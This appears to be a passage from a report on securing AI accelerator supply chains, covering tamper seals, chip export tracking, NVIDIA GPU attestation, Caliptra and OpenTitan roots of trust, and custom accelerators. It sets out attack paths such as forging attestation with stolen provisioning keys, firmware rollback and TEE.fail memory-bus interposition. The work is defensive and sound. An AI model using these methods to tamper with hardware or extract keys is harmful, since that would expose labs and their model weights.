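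These times come from people who had practiced, and learning to carry out an attack well often took much longer than thinking of it. The need for practice is an obstacle for a thief but hardly for an intelligence agency. A Soviet technician with half an hour to bug a typewriter could have fit in a 43-second attack on the seal.

More expensive seals were not necessarily better. DC Velocity's *it's in the way that you use it* quotes the Los Alamos team as saying that electronic seals are often very easy to defeat, and reports its conclusion that how people use a seal matters more than its type. Many inspectors check only that a seal is unbroken and has the right number. The team recommended teaching inspectors how attackers defeat the seal they use, so that inspectors know which marks to look for. It also advised them to compare each seal with an unused one, since people are bad at remembering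 small details, and to lock up spare seals so that attackers can't practice on them.

Maneki gives an example of what happens without training. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited the USS *Mount Whitney*, where the man in charge of encryption keys had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister. The custodian praised the plastic bags the canisters came in because they were great for storing fish bait.

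Random patterns are harder to copy than numbers. In 2013 the security researchers Eric Michaud and Ryan Lackey suggested painting glitter nail polish over a computer's screws and photographing it. Anyone who removes the polish would have to put thousands of flecks back in the same places. A tray maker could do this for pennies, and software could compare the pictures on arrival. Even if people did the checking, at ten seals per rack and two minutes per seal, a cluster of 1,390 racks would take

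1,390 × 10 × 2 / 60 ≈ 460 hours,

or about three months' work for one inspector. But a seal protects only what happens after someone applies it, and a disloyal worker at the plant can tamper with the tray first.

### Tracking AI chips

The US government wants to know where AI chips go because it restricts their sale to China, and smugglers get around the rules by buying through companies in other countries. Reuters reported in August 2025 that officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, usually in the packaging but sometimes in the servers. In December it reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates where a chip is by timing its messages to NVIDIA's computers.

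The timing method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away for each millisecond the reply takes. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000 kilometers. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem closer, someone nearby would have to answer with the chip's secret key.

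Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced one in which they alleged that a group in Texas had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of NVIDIA accelerators, and that workers had relabeled some of them with the name of a fake company. In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

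*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to House investigators that some chips had ended up in China. The lawmakers were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of them. Two days later, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips, but that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His defense is that NVIDIA did not know. If so, its records were not good enough to show where its products went, even with billions of dollars and a criminal investigation at stake.

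The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The checks could be inspections of data centers, written statements from companies or location signals from the chips. In November 2026 the bill was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. Three security companies also backed the bill, though they develop location-tracking technology and would profit from its passage.

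The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for a way to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted," as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic," so a smuggler could prepare for them, and wants inspectors to arrive with little or no warning. Surprise inspections would make smuggling harder to hide, but they would not help a lab that suspects tampering, because a server that was altered but delivered to the right building has not been diverted.

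The same is true of trackers and location signals. An accelerator can answer every message correctly after someone has tampered with the board around it, and a truck can arrive on time with its tracker in place after an agency has spent half an hour with the cargo. These systems protect a seller or a government against a dishonest buyer, whereas the lab is an honest buyer worried about everyone who handled the machine earlier. The lab can still use them to detect an unexplained detour, or to learn that a used accelerator went missing for a year before a dealer offered it for sale.

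Hidden trackers also complicate inspections. A tracker that officials have secretly put in a server has a radio and is not on the parts list, so a lab that finds one has to treat it as a possible implant until someone has taken it apart. The officials may not want to say it is theirs.

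## NVIDIA's GPU attestation and the chipmaker's keys

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. A lab can run the check without opening the rack or relying on the BMC. But NVIDIA issues the GPU's identity, signs its firmware and publishes the values that the lab compares the firmware with. The lab therefore has to trust NVIDIA and anyone else who can use NVIDIA's keys.

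Attestation is part of confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret from the people who run the machine. To do this, a GPU needs an Intel or AMD server processor running a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Software in this virtual machine checks the GPU and then sends it the model weights over an encrypted connection.

### How the check works

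NVIDIA has published only parts of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs much of the rest. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source driver and recorded what passed between it and an H100.

During manufacture, the factory burns a device identity key into fuses that only a security processor inside the GPU can read. An NVIDIA authority signs a certificate that ties the key to a genuine GPU.

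When the machine starts, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Some boards have a separate security controller, made by Microchip, which checks the first piece of firmware before code fixed in the GPU checks it again. This firmware runs on the Foundation Security Processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the processor starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. It then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip and starts a third processor, the Secure Processor. The order may differ on Blackwell. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports signs in the driver that the Secure Processor can start the GPU System Processor, rather than the reverse.

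As the firmware loads, the GPU stores up to 64 measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the firmware and important settings. Measuring every register and memory cell would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose the values that matter most for security. The GPU also combines its fused secret with some of the measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.

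The lab's software, called the verifier, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU puts the number in a report with its measurements and signs the report with the attestation key. An attacker who replays an old report will fail because that report contains a different number.

The verifier checks the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, since an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false one. It queries an NVIDIA service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, and then checks the signature on the report. It then downloads the reference values for the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board, and compares them with the measurements in the report. If every check passes, the lab can allow the GPU to start work.

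The documentation for Intel's verification service includes a sample result for a server with Blackwell B200s (Intel, 2026). For each GPU, the result records that debugging is off, the random number matches and the certificates are valid. The service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a lab could check 100,000 accelerators with 12,500 requests. Unlike microscopy or X-rays, this method works easily at the scale of a cluster.

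The verifier can also reject a genuine GPU. NVIDIA warned that some Hopper GPUs were failing attestation because it had introduced a way to repair faulty memory channels. The repair changes the measurements, and older drivers did not recognize the new values. A newer driver fixes the problem, but an operator who has seen many harmless failures may be slow to investigate a real one.

Confidential computing slows AI work only a little if the operator sets it up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3 percent when running language models on B200s, and 10 to 13 percent when training on eight of them. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. The researchers work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they tested its speed, not its security. They used a single server, so they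 did not measure traffic between servers, which matters a great deal in a training cluster. Blackwell encrypts data on the fast links between GPUs in a server, while Hopper does not, as Gu and colleagues noted in 2025.

### From NVIDIA's root to its factories

The H100's certificate chain has five certificates. NVIDIA's root is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioner, the individual device and the device's attestation key. The provisioner's key would be the most useful to an attacker, because it signs the certificates of individual GPUs.

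NVIDIA explains more about who holds such keys for its network equipment than for its GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) describes the chain for the security chip, or TPM, in a switch tray. The company manages the root centrally and keeps the next key at its headquarters. Below that, each factory has its own signing authority, which certifies the devices made there. A state that stole one factory's key could therefore forge identities for switch trays without breaking into headquarters.

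The guide that includes this description, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, covers switch chips, BlueField-3 and three generations of ConnectX network cards, but no GPUs. NVIDIA's public certificate site likewise offers root certificates for BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7.

| Product | Certificates below NVIDIA's root |
|---|---|
| H100 GPU | Model, provisioner, device identity, attestation key |
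| Security chip in a switch tray | Headquarters authority, factory authority, attestation key |
| ConnectX-9 network card | Two stored in the device image, one added during manufacture, two created at startup |

Gu and colleagues name the GPU's certificates but do not say where NVIDIA keeps the provisioner's key. NVIDIA may use factory authorities for GPUs too, since each GPU needs a certificate during production. Alternatively, it could have the factories send certificate requests to headquarters, which would leave fewer copies of the key to steal. A lab that relies on GPU attestation should ask NVIDIA which arrangement it uses and whether a contractor's staff can reach the key.

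Some devices also accept certificates from their owner. NVIDIA lets customers add their own certificate chains to the ConnectX-9 alongside the company's. A lab could certify each card after inspecting it and later reject any card without that certificate. The external root-of-trust chips in NVIDIA's switch systems support only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's own root (NVIDIA, 2026).

### What a lab can check without NVIDIA

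A lab can run the verifier on its own computers, choosing the random number, checking the signatures against a stored root certificate and comparing the measurements. It can also send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which does this work and returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA also offers one service for reference values and another for revocation.

According to Intel's documentation, a local verifier can replace the request to NVIDIA for a verdict, but it still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Using a local verifier lets the lab keep working if NVIDIA's verdict service fails.

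This is awkward for a cluster with no internet connection. The lab could carry the reference files in by hand, because NVIDIA signs them and the verifier can detect changes. Revocation is harder to handle this way. If NVIDIA discovers on Tuesday that a key was stolen, a status file the lab copied on Monday will still list the key as good. The lab can't count on old certificates expiring either, since the sample device certificates in Intel's documentation are valid until the year 9999.

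Intel's service verifies Intel's own processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's verdict in the combined result, so the lab gets no independent check of the GPU. If the lab chooses the local verifier, NVIDIA still supplies the values that count as correct.

### Four attackers

An older chip relabeled as an H100 will fail the check. Copying a genuine GPU's certificate doesn't help the counterfeiter, because the fake cannot sign the lab's random number without that GPU's private key. The counterfeiter could instead forward the random number to a real GPU elsewhere and return its answer. The verifier guards against this by fetching the report over its encrypted connection to the GPU, but this works only if the server's own processor is trustworthy.

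An attacker who loads old firmware has a better chance, because NVIDIA signed it. Suppose version 2 of some firmware fixes a serious flaw and the attacker reinstalls version 1. The signature is valid, so the lab must also check the version. NVIDIA has authenticated firmware since its Volta generation and later added a way for the GPU to refuse revoked firmware, but this stops version 1 only if NVIDIA has revoked it.

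The comparison with reference values may not stop it either. The verifier reads the version from the report and downloads the values for that version, so an accurate report from version 1 will match. The lab should set a minimum version and reject anything older, even if the signatures and measurements are correct. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists revocation status and the reason for a revocation among the results a lab's software can use in such rules.

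A state holding a provisioning key can fake a GPU's attestation without old firmware. It can create its own identity key and sign a certificate that identifies it as a genuine GPU's. It can then answer the lab's challenge with a report containing the right random number and the measurements NVIDIA publishes. The verifier will find a valid signature at every level because the state signed the certificate with a real NVIDIA key.

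The state would still have to tamper with the server. A genuine GPU won't load unsigned firmware, so the state might add a device that answers attestation requests in the GPU's place and reads the model weights as they pass through. This would be difficult, but an agency with a billion dollars and help at a circuit-board plant could attempt it.

The revocation service might expose the forgery if it keeps a list of every certificate NVIDIA has issued and rejects the rest, but the internet standard for these services does not require such a list. A status of "good" may mean only that nobody has revoked a certificate with that serial number, and the state could copy the serial number from a real GPU's certificate. If NVIDIA learned of the theft, it could revoke the provisioner's certificate, but every genuine GPU certified under it would also fail until NVIDIA issued replacement certificates.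 A lab with 100,000 accelerators in the middle of a training run might be tempted to ignore the revocation.

The state could instead copy one chip's identity key when the factory installs it. A device with the copied key would also have a genuine certificate. A lab can search its cluster for two devices with the same identity, but it won't find a duplicate if an intelligence agency keeps the original chip out of the cluster.

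A fab that altered the circuit could pass attestation without stealing a key. The chip would still have its proper identity key and run NVIDIA's firmware, so swapping logic cells elsewhere on the chip would not change the attestation report. The fab also makes the circuits that take the measurements, and could alter them to produce the expected values. Detecting these changes requires an inspection of the silicon like the one in Bochum.

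### What NVIDIA keeps closed

Gu and colleagues could study the driver, because NVIDIA publishes its source code, but not the firmware on the GPU's security processors. They had to infer what those processors do from messages, patents and talks, which sometimes disagree. NVIDIA's patents say the Secure Processor produces the attestation report, while a company presentation says the Foundation Security Processor does. The researchers point out that this makes little difference to a user, who has to trust both. But the disagreement shows how little an outsider can confirm about the part of the chip that signs the report.

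Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the server once confidential mode is on. Their program read all 4.2 million positions in the register space. In normal mode, about 8 percent returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with only 1,042 positions in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those 1,042 are harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

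The researchers found smaller leaks in the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some of their metadata was not. An attacker who controlled the server could see when commands ran and perhaps change their order. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings exposed the weights, but the researchers could examine only part of the system.

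NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks the design is meant to resist, includes an attacker who controls the server's operating system and BMC, installs firmware on the GPU or intercepts its connection to the processor. It excludes sabotage that only stops the machine. It also excludes opening the sealed package to probe the wires between the GPU and its memory, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

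For that reason, the GPU does not encrypt the memory inside its package. This makes sense for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but it is less reassuring for a lab worried about suppliers, because a packaging plant has access to the memory connections before it seals the package. A trojan in the base chip of a memory stack could read the unencrypted weights, and attestation would not reveal it unless the trojan changed a measured value.

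### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the processor's side of the system for less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used secondhand equipment to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The traffic was encrypted, but the same data at the same memory address always produced the same encrypted value. The researchers used these repeated values to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign false statements about any machine, and Intel's checks would accept them. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software running in a confidential virtual machine.

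The researchers took a valid attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without breaking the GPU or stealing its identity key. They then ran AI work with no protection, while the user's software received a successful result from NVIDIA's checks. A GPU report proves that a genuine GPU somewhere is in a good state. The user relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work, and the researchers could forge that confirmation.

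The vendors did not promise a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says its products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no plans for mitigations. NVIDIA told reporters that physical security, combined with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs. These replies match the companies' earlier documentation, which left physical security to the data center's operator. Many customers had bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator.

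A lab that owns and guards its data center is better protected than those customers, because a spy would have to get equipment into the server room. But if an agency holding a server in transit can run it long enough to extract the key, it can send the server on without adding any part that an X-ray would show. The agency could later use the key to make its own computer pass for the lab's server.

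Repairing the weakness requires new hardware. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the encryption on existing processors. Nearly a year later, Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix. Intel's older processors for personal computers had a feature that resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

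Companies have turned to proving who owns a machine instead. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, an owner signs a certificate containing a processor's unique number, and the verifier checks that the attestation comes from a processor on the owner's list. AMD has a similar system for cloud providers. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company in Japan, designed a version that covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In tests on Intel's systems, it added about 5 milliseconds to each check. An attestation made with a key from a machine that isn't on the list would fail.

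Sakurai, however, excludes supply-chain tampering and makes the owner responsible for buying sound machines. If an agency extracts a server's key before delivery, the lab will endorse the stolen key when it adds that server to its list. Sakurai suggests resetting the processor's platform secrets when the owner installs it. A lab should do this on every Intel server that supports it, since it takes little effort and should make keys stolen in transit useless. But a reset won't help if the device that reads the memory is still attached.

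Guards and reset procedures also do not protect against flaws that an attacker can exploit through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors without touching the hardware. They took over the processor's built-in security processor and read the secret from the circuit that controls the fuses. AMD derives its attestation keys from this secret and the firmware version, so anyone who extracts it could make an outdated machine appear fully updated. The attack does not work on NVIDIA's GPUs, but they too depend on a secret stored in fuses that only a security processor is supposed to read.

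### If the chipmaker is the adversary

NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons to keep its products trustworthy. The danger is that someone else will use its keys, or that a government will force the company to use them. A lab would struggle to distinguish the two cases, because in both it receives something with a valid NVIDIA signature.

In early 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software. Criminals then used them to sign malware, and Windows accepted some of it even though the certificates had expired. The leaked certificates were not the keys for GPU firmware or device identities, which NVIDIA presumably guards much more closely. But stolen signing credentials can remain useful to attackers after the owner knows about the theft.

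States have gone after the secrets that manufacturers put in devices. In 2011, hackers stole information about SecurID login tokens from RSA. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin soon suffered an attack linked to the theft, and RSA offered to replace customers' tokens. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an operation by British and American intelligence agencies to steal encryption keys from Gemalto, which makes SIM cards for phones. Gemalto concluded that the agencies had probably broken into its office network, but denied that they could have taken keys on a large scale. A provisioning key for AI accelerators would be at least as attractive to an intelligence agency, because one key could be used to authenticate a great many devices.

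A government can also ask for a signature instead of stealing the key. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by writing special software, which the phone would run only with Apple's signature. Apple fought the order in public, and the government withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether it could compel Apple to help. A similar order to NVIDIA might come with a secrecy requirement. This is probably a small part of the risk for an American lab whose main worry is China, but it matters more to a lab in a country whose interests differ from those of the US government.

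A malicious update would be the simplest way to use such power. NVIDIA distributes the firmware for the GPU System Processor with its ordinary driver, so a routine driver update can replace the code that manages the GPU. If NVIDIA signed a harmful version and published matching reference values, attestation would confirm that the GPU was running what NVIDIA had released. The lab would have a signed record of what it ran, which would make the attack easier to trace afterward, but attestation would give no warning beforehand.

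Labs can check for an update made only for them by comparing the fingerprints of their driver and reference files with those of other customers' copies. A public log of every release would make this easier, since NVIDIA, or a thief with its key, would have to show a targeted version to everyone. Waiting a few weeks before installing an update would give others time to find problems, but would leave the lab with any flaws the update fixes in the meantime. These measures don't help much if the harmful code goes to every customer and looks like an ordinary bug.

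A lab can also record each GPU's identity on delivery and refuse any other, which stops a state from introducing a forged GPU later. This doesn't protect against a forged GPU in the original shipment.

### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower Hopper accelerator designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that unnamed American experts had called NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely mature.

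NVIDIA denied the allegation in a statement carried by PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), saying that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It argued that a deliberate backdoor would also be a gift to hackers. That is a good reason not to build one, but a buyer can't use it to verify what is in a particular chip.

Both sides had other interests in the dispute. NVIDIA wanted to keep selling to China, while Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic accelerators and so had a motive to make an American one look unsafe. The absence of published evidence counts against the accusation, but it would count more if outsiders could examine the firmware and chip layout where such a feature would be hidden.

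The H20 supports confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, so a Chinese company could request signed reports from its H20s and check them against NVIDIA's reference values. A match would be good evidence that nobody had replaced NVIDIA's firmware on the way to China, but it would not address the regulator's complaint, which was about what NVIDIA itself might have put in the chips.

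An American lab using the same GPUs has the same evidence, and usually accepts it because the lab trusts NVIDIA and the US government more than China does. That trust is reasonable for most American labs, but it comes from NVIDIA's reputation, its incentives and the law, and the attestation report does not add to it. A buyer without that trust would have to inspect the design or use a root of trust that NVIDIA does not control.

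## Open roots of trust and accelerators designed by their buyers

NVIDIA does not publish the firmware of its GPUs' security processors, but in 2022 it joined AMD, Google and Microsoft in founding Caliptra, a project that publishes a complete root of trust. Chipmakers can build this block of circuitry into processors, accelerators and network cards, and a device's owner can add keys that the chipmaker does not hold. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI go further by designing their own accelerators.

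### What the Caliptra project publishes

Caliptra's developers release its circuit description, firmware and specification under a free license. They also release their tests and results, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog. Anyone can contribute, but the four founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a set of slides from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. If each founder has one vote, no single company can force a change through.

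The whole block has 1,640,145 logic gates, and about 62 percent of them handle encryption and keys. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in an H100. Reviewers can study a design of that size thoroughly, but the rest of the accelerator remains closed.

### How a chip starts with Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes two ways to start a chip. In passive mode, the chip's own startup code fetches each piece of firmware, measures it, and gives Caliptra the measurement before running the firmware. Caliptra checks only its own firmware. In subsystem mode, a component such as the baseboard management controller (BMC) sends in the firmware, and Caliptra checks each piece before the chip can run it.

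Caliptra's passive mode relies on startup code that the chipmaker writes and may keep secret. If that code has a backdoor, it could measure the clean firmware and then run something else, and Caliptra would sign a false report with a valid key. Subsystem mode protects against this much better, so a lab should ask which mode a chip uses.

Caliptra also keeps a history of its firmware since the last full restart. Suppose one accelerator was updated from version A to B and then to C, while another went straight from A to C. Both now run C, but if B had a serious flaw, someone may have used it to attack the first accelerator. At each update, Caliptra changes a stored value:

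new value = SHA-384(old value, new measurement)

SHA-384 is a standard function that turns any data into a short digital fingerprint. The two accelerators end up with different values, and nobody can practically find a later measurement that would hide version B. A lab can check the history by repeating the calculation from the device's update log and comparing the result with the value that Caliptra signed. The log needs no protection against tampering, because an altered log would produce a result that doesn't match the signed value.

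### Keys that the owner controls

Like an NVIDIA GPU, a Caliptra device gets a secret in the factory and a certificate from its maker. To limit the damage if a spy copies the secret, Caliptra has two 16-byte slots for random values that the owner adds after delivery. The owner can fill each slot only once. The device combines these values with the factory secret to produce a new identity key, which a spy with only the factory secret can't calculate. After filling a slot, the owner restarts the device, records the new key and rejects any other key.

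The lab is most exposed when it records the new key. That key's certificate is signed with the device's old identity, which a spy with the factory secret can also use. If the spy can intercept the connection, the lab may record the spy's key instead of the device's. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on that certificate alone. A lab could connect each device directly to a clean computer in a guarded room, although an implant inside the server could still interfere. The new key also gives no protection if someone reads the chip's fuses after the owner has filled the slots, for example during an outside repair.

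Owners can control Caliptra's firmware as well, because it carries both the vendor's signature and the owner's. If the chip stores a fingerprint of the owner's key in its fuses, Caliptra refuses firmware that the owner hasn't signed. A government that forced the vendor to sign a harmful version would then also need a signature from the lab that owns the chip, and the lab could compare the firmware with the published code before signing. But chipmakers can choose to leave out the fuses for the owner's key.

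A lab that rents its accelerators isn't their owner in this sense. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a new specification that would let both data-center operators and their tenants install identity certificates. The device creates a key and signs a request that ties the key to the device's existing identity and current firmware. The alliance expects Caliptra to adopt the specification.

### Products that contain Caliptra

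Bryankel reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no products. The clearest examples are chips that manage servers. *AST2700 Enablement Guide* lists Caliptra as part of Aspeed's AST2700, the successor to the baseboard management controller (BMC) on NVIDIA's BlueField-4. QEMU, a program that simulates computers, has code for starting the AST2700 with Caliptra. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-control chips. These chips could make it harder to load altered BMC firmware, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in vendor-signed firmware.

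It is harder to tell which accelerators contain Caliptra. Google lists Caliptra as part of its server security and describes its use in processors, GPUs and Google's own accelerators (TPUs), but does not name a TPU generation. Microsoft (2025) also includes Caliptra in its server design. NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs use the company's own security processors instead.

### OpenTitan's separate chip

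OpenTitan is an open design for a separate security chip. Google developed it with the chipmaker Nuvoton, the engineering organization lowRISC and others. CNX Software's *Nuvoton introduces the first security chip based on OpenTitan open-source silicon* (2025) reported that Nuvoton had started making the first production-ready chip, which would go into Chromebooks and data centers later that year. Google also uses OpenTitan in its Titan security chips.

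OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes separate identities for the chip's maker and its owner. The maker signs an early piece of startup code, and the owner signs the bootloader that follows, so both have to approve what the chip runs.

A separate chip can check firmware for a processor that has no open root of trust. But the wires between the chips are exposed, and an attacker can add a circuit there, much as Trammell Hudson did on a Supermicro board. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can get around a separate root of trust this way. Caliptra is harder to attack because it sits inside the chip it protects. Google uses both Caliptra and a separate root-of-trust chip.

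### Independent firmware reviews

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-center designs, runs a program of independent security reviews called SAFE. A vendor hires an approved firm and shows it the source code, and the firm issues a signed report containing the fingerprint of the firmware it reviewed. A lab can compare that fingerprint with the one in a device's attestation to check that the device's firmware was reviewed by someone other than the vendor. Vendors don't have to publish their code, so the program also works for closed firmware.

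Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to review Caliptra under this program in August and September 2023. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, the company later released the firmware for its Integrated HSM, a chip that protects encryption keys in its servers. It published a SAFE report alongside the code.

These reviews are probably good at finding ordinary mistakes. But the vendor chooses and pays the reviewer, and a two-month review is short compared with the years an SL5 attacker can spend hiding a flaw. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws, as OpenBMC's login bugs showed. The lab also needs a new report whenever the firmware changes.

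### From the published design to the silicon

A lab can read Caliptra's code but can't see whether the foundry built the circuit it describes. Each chipmaker turns the code into a layout with its own tools and its foundry's cells, so the same block looks different in different chips. The original specification also left out circuit blocks from the foundry, physical protections and testing after manufacture, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022).

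An inspector would therefore need the chipmaker's layout file and proof that the layout implements the same logic as the published code. Chipmakers already have software for such proofs, but they have a security reason to guard the layout, because the circuit contains a key that unscrambles each device's factory secret.

Caliptra is small enough to make inspection practical. The 28-nanometer chip in the Bochum study had nearly 1.5 million cells, about as many as Caliptra has gates, and the researchers photographed it in 36 hours. The smaller cells of a modern accelerator would take longer, but one microscope might photograph the Caliptra block in days or weeks, compared with years for the whole processor.

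An attacker who expected this inspection would put the trojan somewhere else, such as the memory controller, where Caliptra's reports would not reveal it. Opening the rest of the chip's design would help, but even a small chip can be hard to open completely. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes a 22-nanometer chip for high-assurance uses as "mostly open".

### Five buyers that design their own accelerators

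| Buyer and chip | Design | Device keys | Processor made by | Server assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google with Broadcom and MediaTek | Google | TSMC | Contractors, using Google's board designs |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's Annapurna Labs, with outside help | Amazon | TSMC | Contractors, using Amazon's designs |
| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft | Presumably Microsoft | TSMC | Contractors, using Microsoft's designs |
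| Meta MTIA | Meta with Broadcom | Not disclosed | TSMC | Contractors, using Meta's designs |
| OpenAI accelerator | OpenAI with Broadcom | Not disclosed | TSMC, according to press reports | Not fully disclosed; Broadcom helps develop the racks |

Google has given the most detail about its keys. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, its security chips receive their identities in a closed, unstaffed room at an outside packaging and testing plant. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses. A Google device called the Scribe then signs the chip's public key, which goes into a Google database. The Scribe never receives the secret, and it loses its signing key when its power goes off, so a thief can't simply unplug it and take the key.

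This makes it much harder for a worker at the plant to copy keys. A corrupt foundry could still work out the secrets without visiting the room, because it makes the circuit that generates the random numbers and could alter it to produce predictable ones.

Google also distrusts everything outside the chip package, including circuit boards and cables, and encrypts data accordingly. That is a sensible defense against contract manufacturers. But high-bandwidth memory sits inside the package, so Google still has to trust the companies that make it and the plant that joins it to the processor.

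Amazon runs its servers with Nitro, a proprietary system of its own security chips and network cards. Microsoft also designs the modules, servers and racks around Maia. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design accelerators and develop systems with Broadcom, which would also supply the network equipment. The companies planned 10 gigawatts of these systems, with the first due in the second half of 2026.

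The main security advantage of designing an accelerator is access to its design files. The buyer can search the code for trojans, exclude the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues identified, and compare finished chips with the layout. NVIDIA's customers can do none of this. However, a partner such as Broadcom may do much of the physical design, so the buyer still needs a contractual right to the final layout file.

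Buyers that design their own accelerators still depend on NVIDIA's suppliers. TSMC makes the processors, and the memory comes from the same three companies that supply NVIDIA. A few companies sell most of the software for designing chips, and buyers license circuit blocks from others. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 server processor likewise uses an Arm design and TSMC's 3-nanometer process, according to *Microsoft Announces New Custom CPU Powered by Arm* (2025).

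Broadcom works with three of the five buyers, so a spy there might be able to reach all three. Google has spread its risk somewhat by having Broadcom work on its latest training chip and MediaTek on the version for running models, according to Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer* (2026).

An attacker also knows where a custom chip is going. Someone who alters the masks for Maia reaches only Microsoft's data centers, without intercepting a shipment. Microsoft should therefore inspect samples of its own chips, since no other buyer is likely to find a trojan in them.

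Most AI labs will use such chips without designing them. Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, according to Techzine's *Google launches long awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing*. For those machines, Anthropic has to trust Google instead of NVIDIA. Using both companies' accelerators makes it less likely that one attack will stop all of Anthropic's work, but a thief can still steal a model's weights from any one weak system that holds them.

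### Recognizing a GPU by its timing

A lab can also try to recognize an accelerator without using anyone's keys. A GPU has many processing units at different distances from its memory, so each takes a slightly different time to read data. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses these delays as a fingerprint. Its program runs as ordinary software on a rented GPU and needs no access to the firmware.

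The fingerprint stayed stable over six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. A unit's delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025 percent. The researchers then compared the 170 processing units on that card with the 188 on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. They removed one unit's timing pattern at a time and assigned it to the card with the most similar remaining pattern. All 358 assignments were correct.

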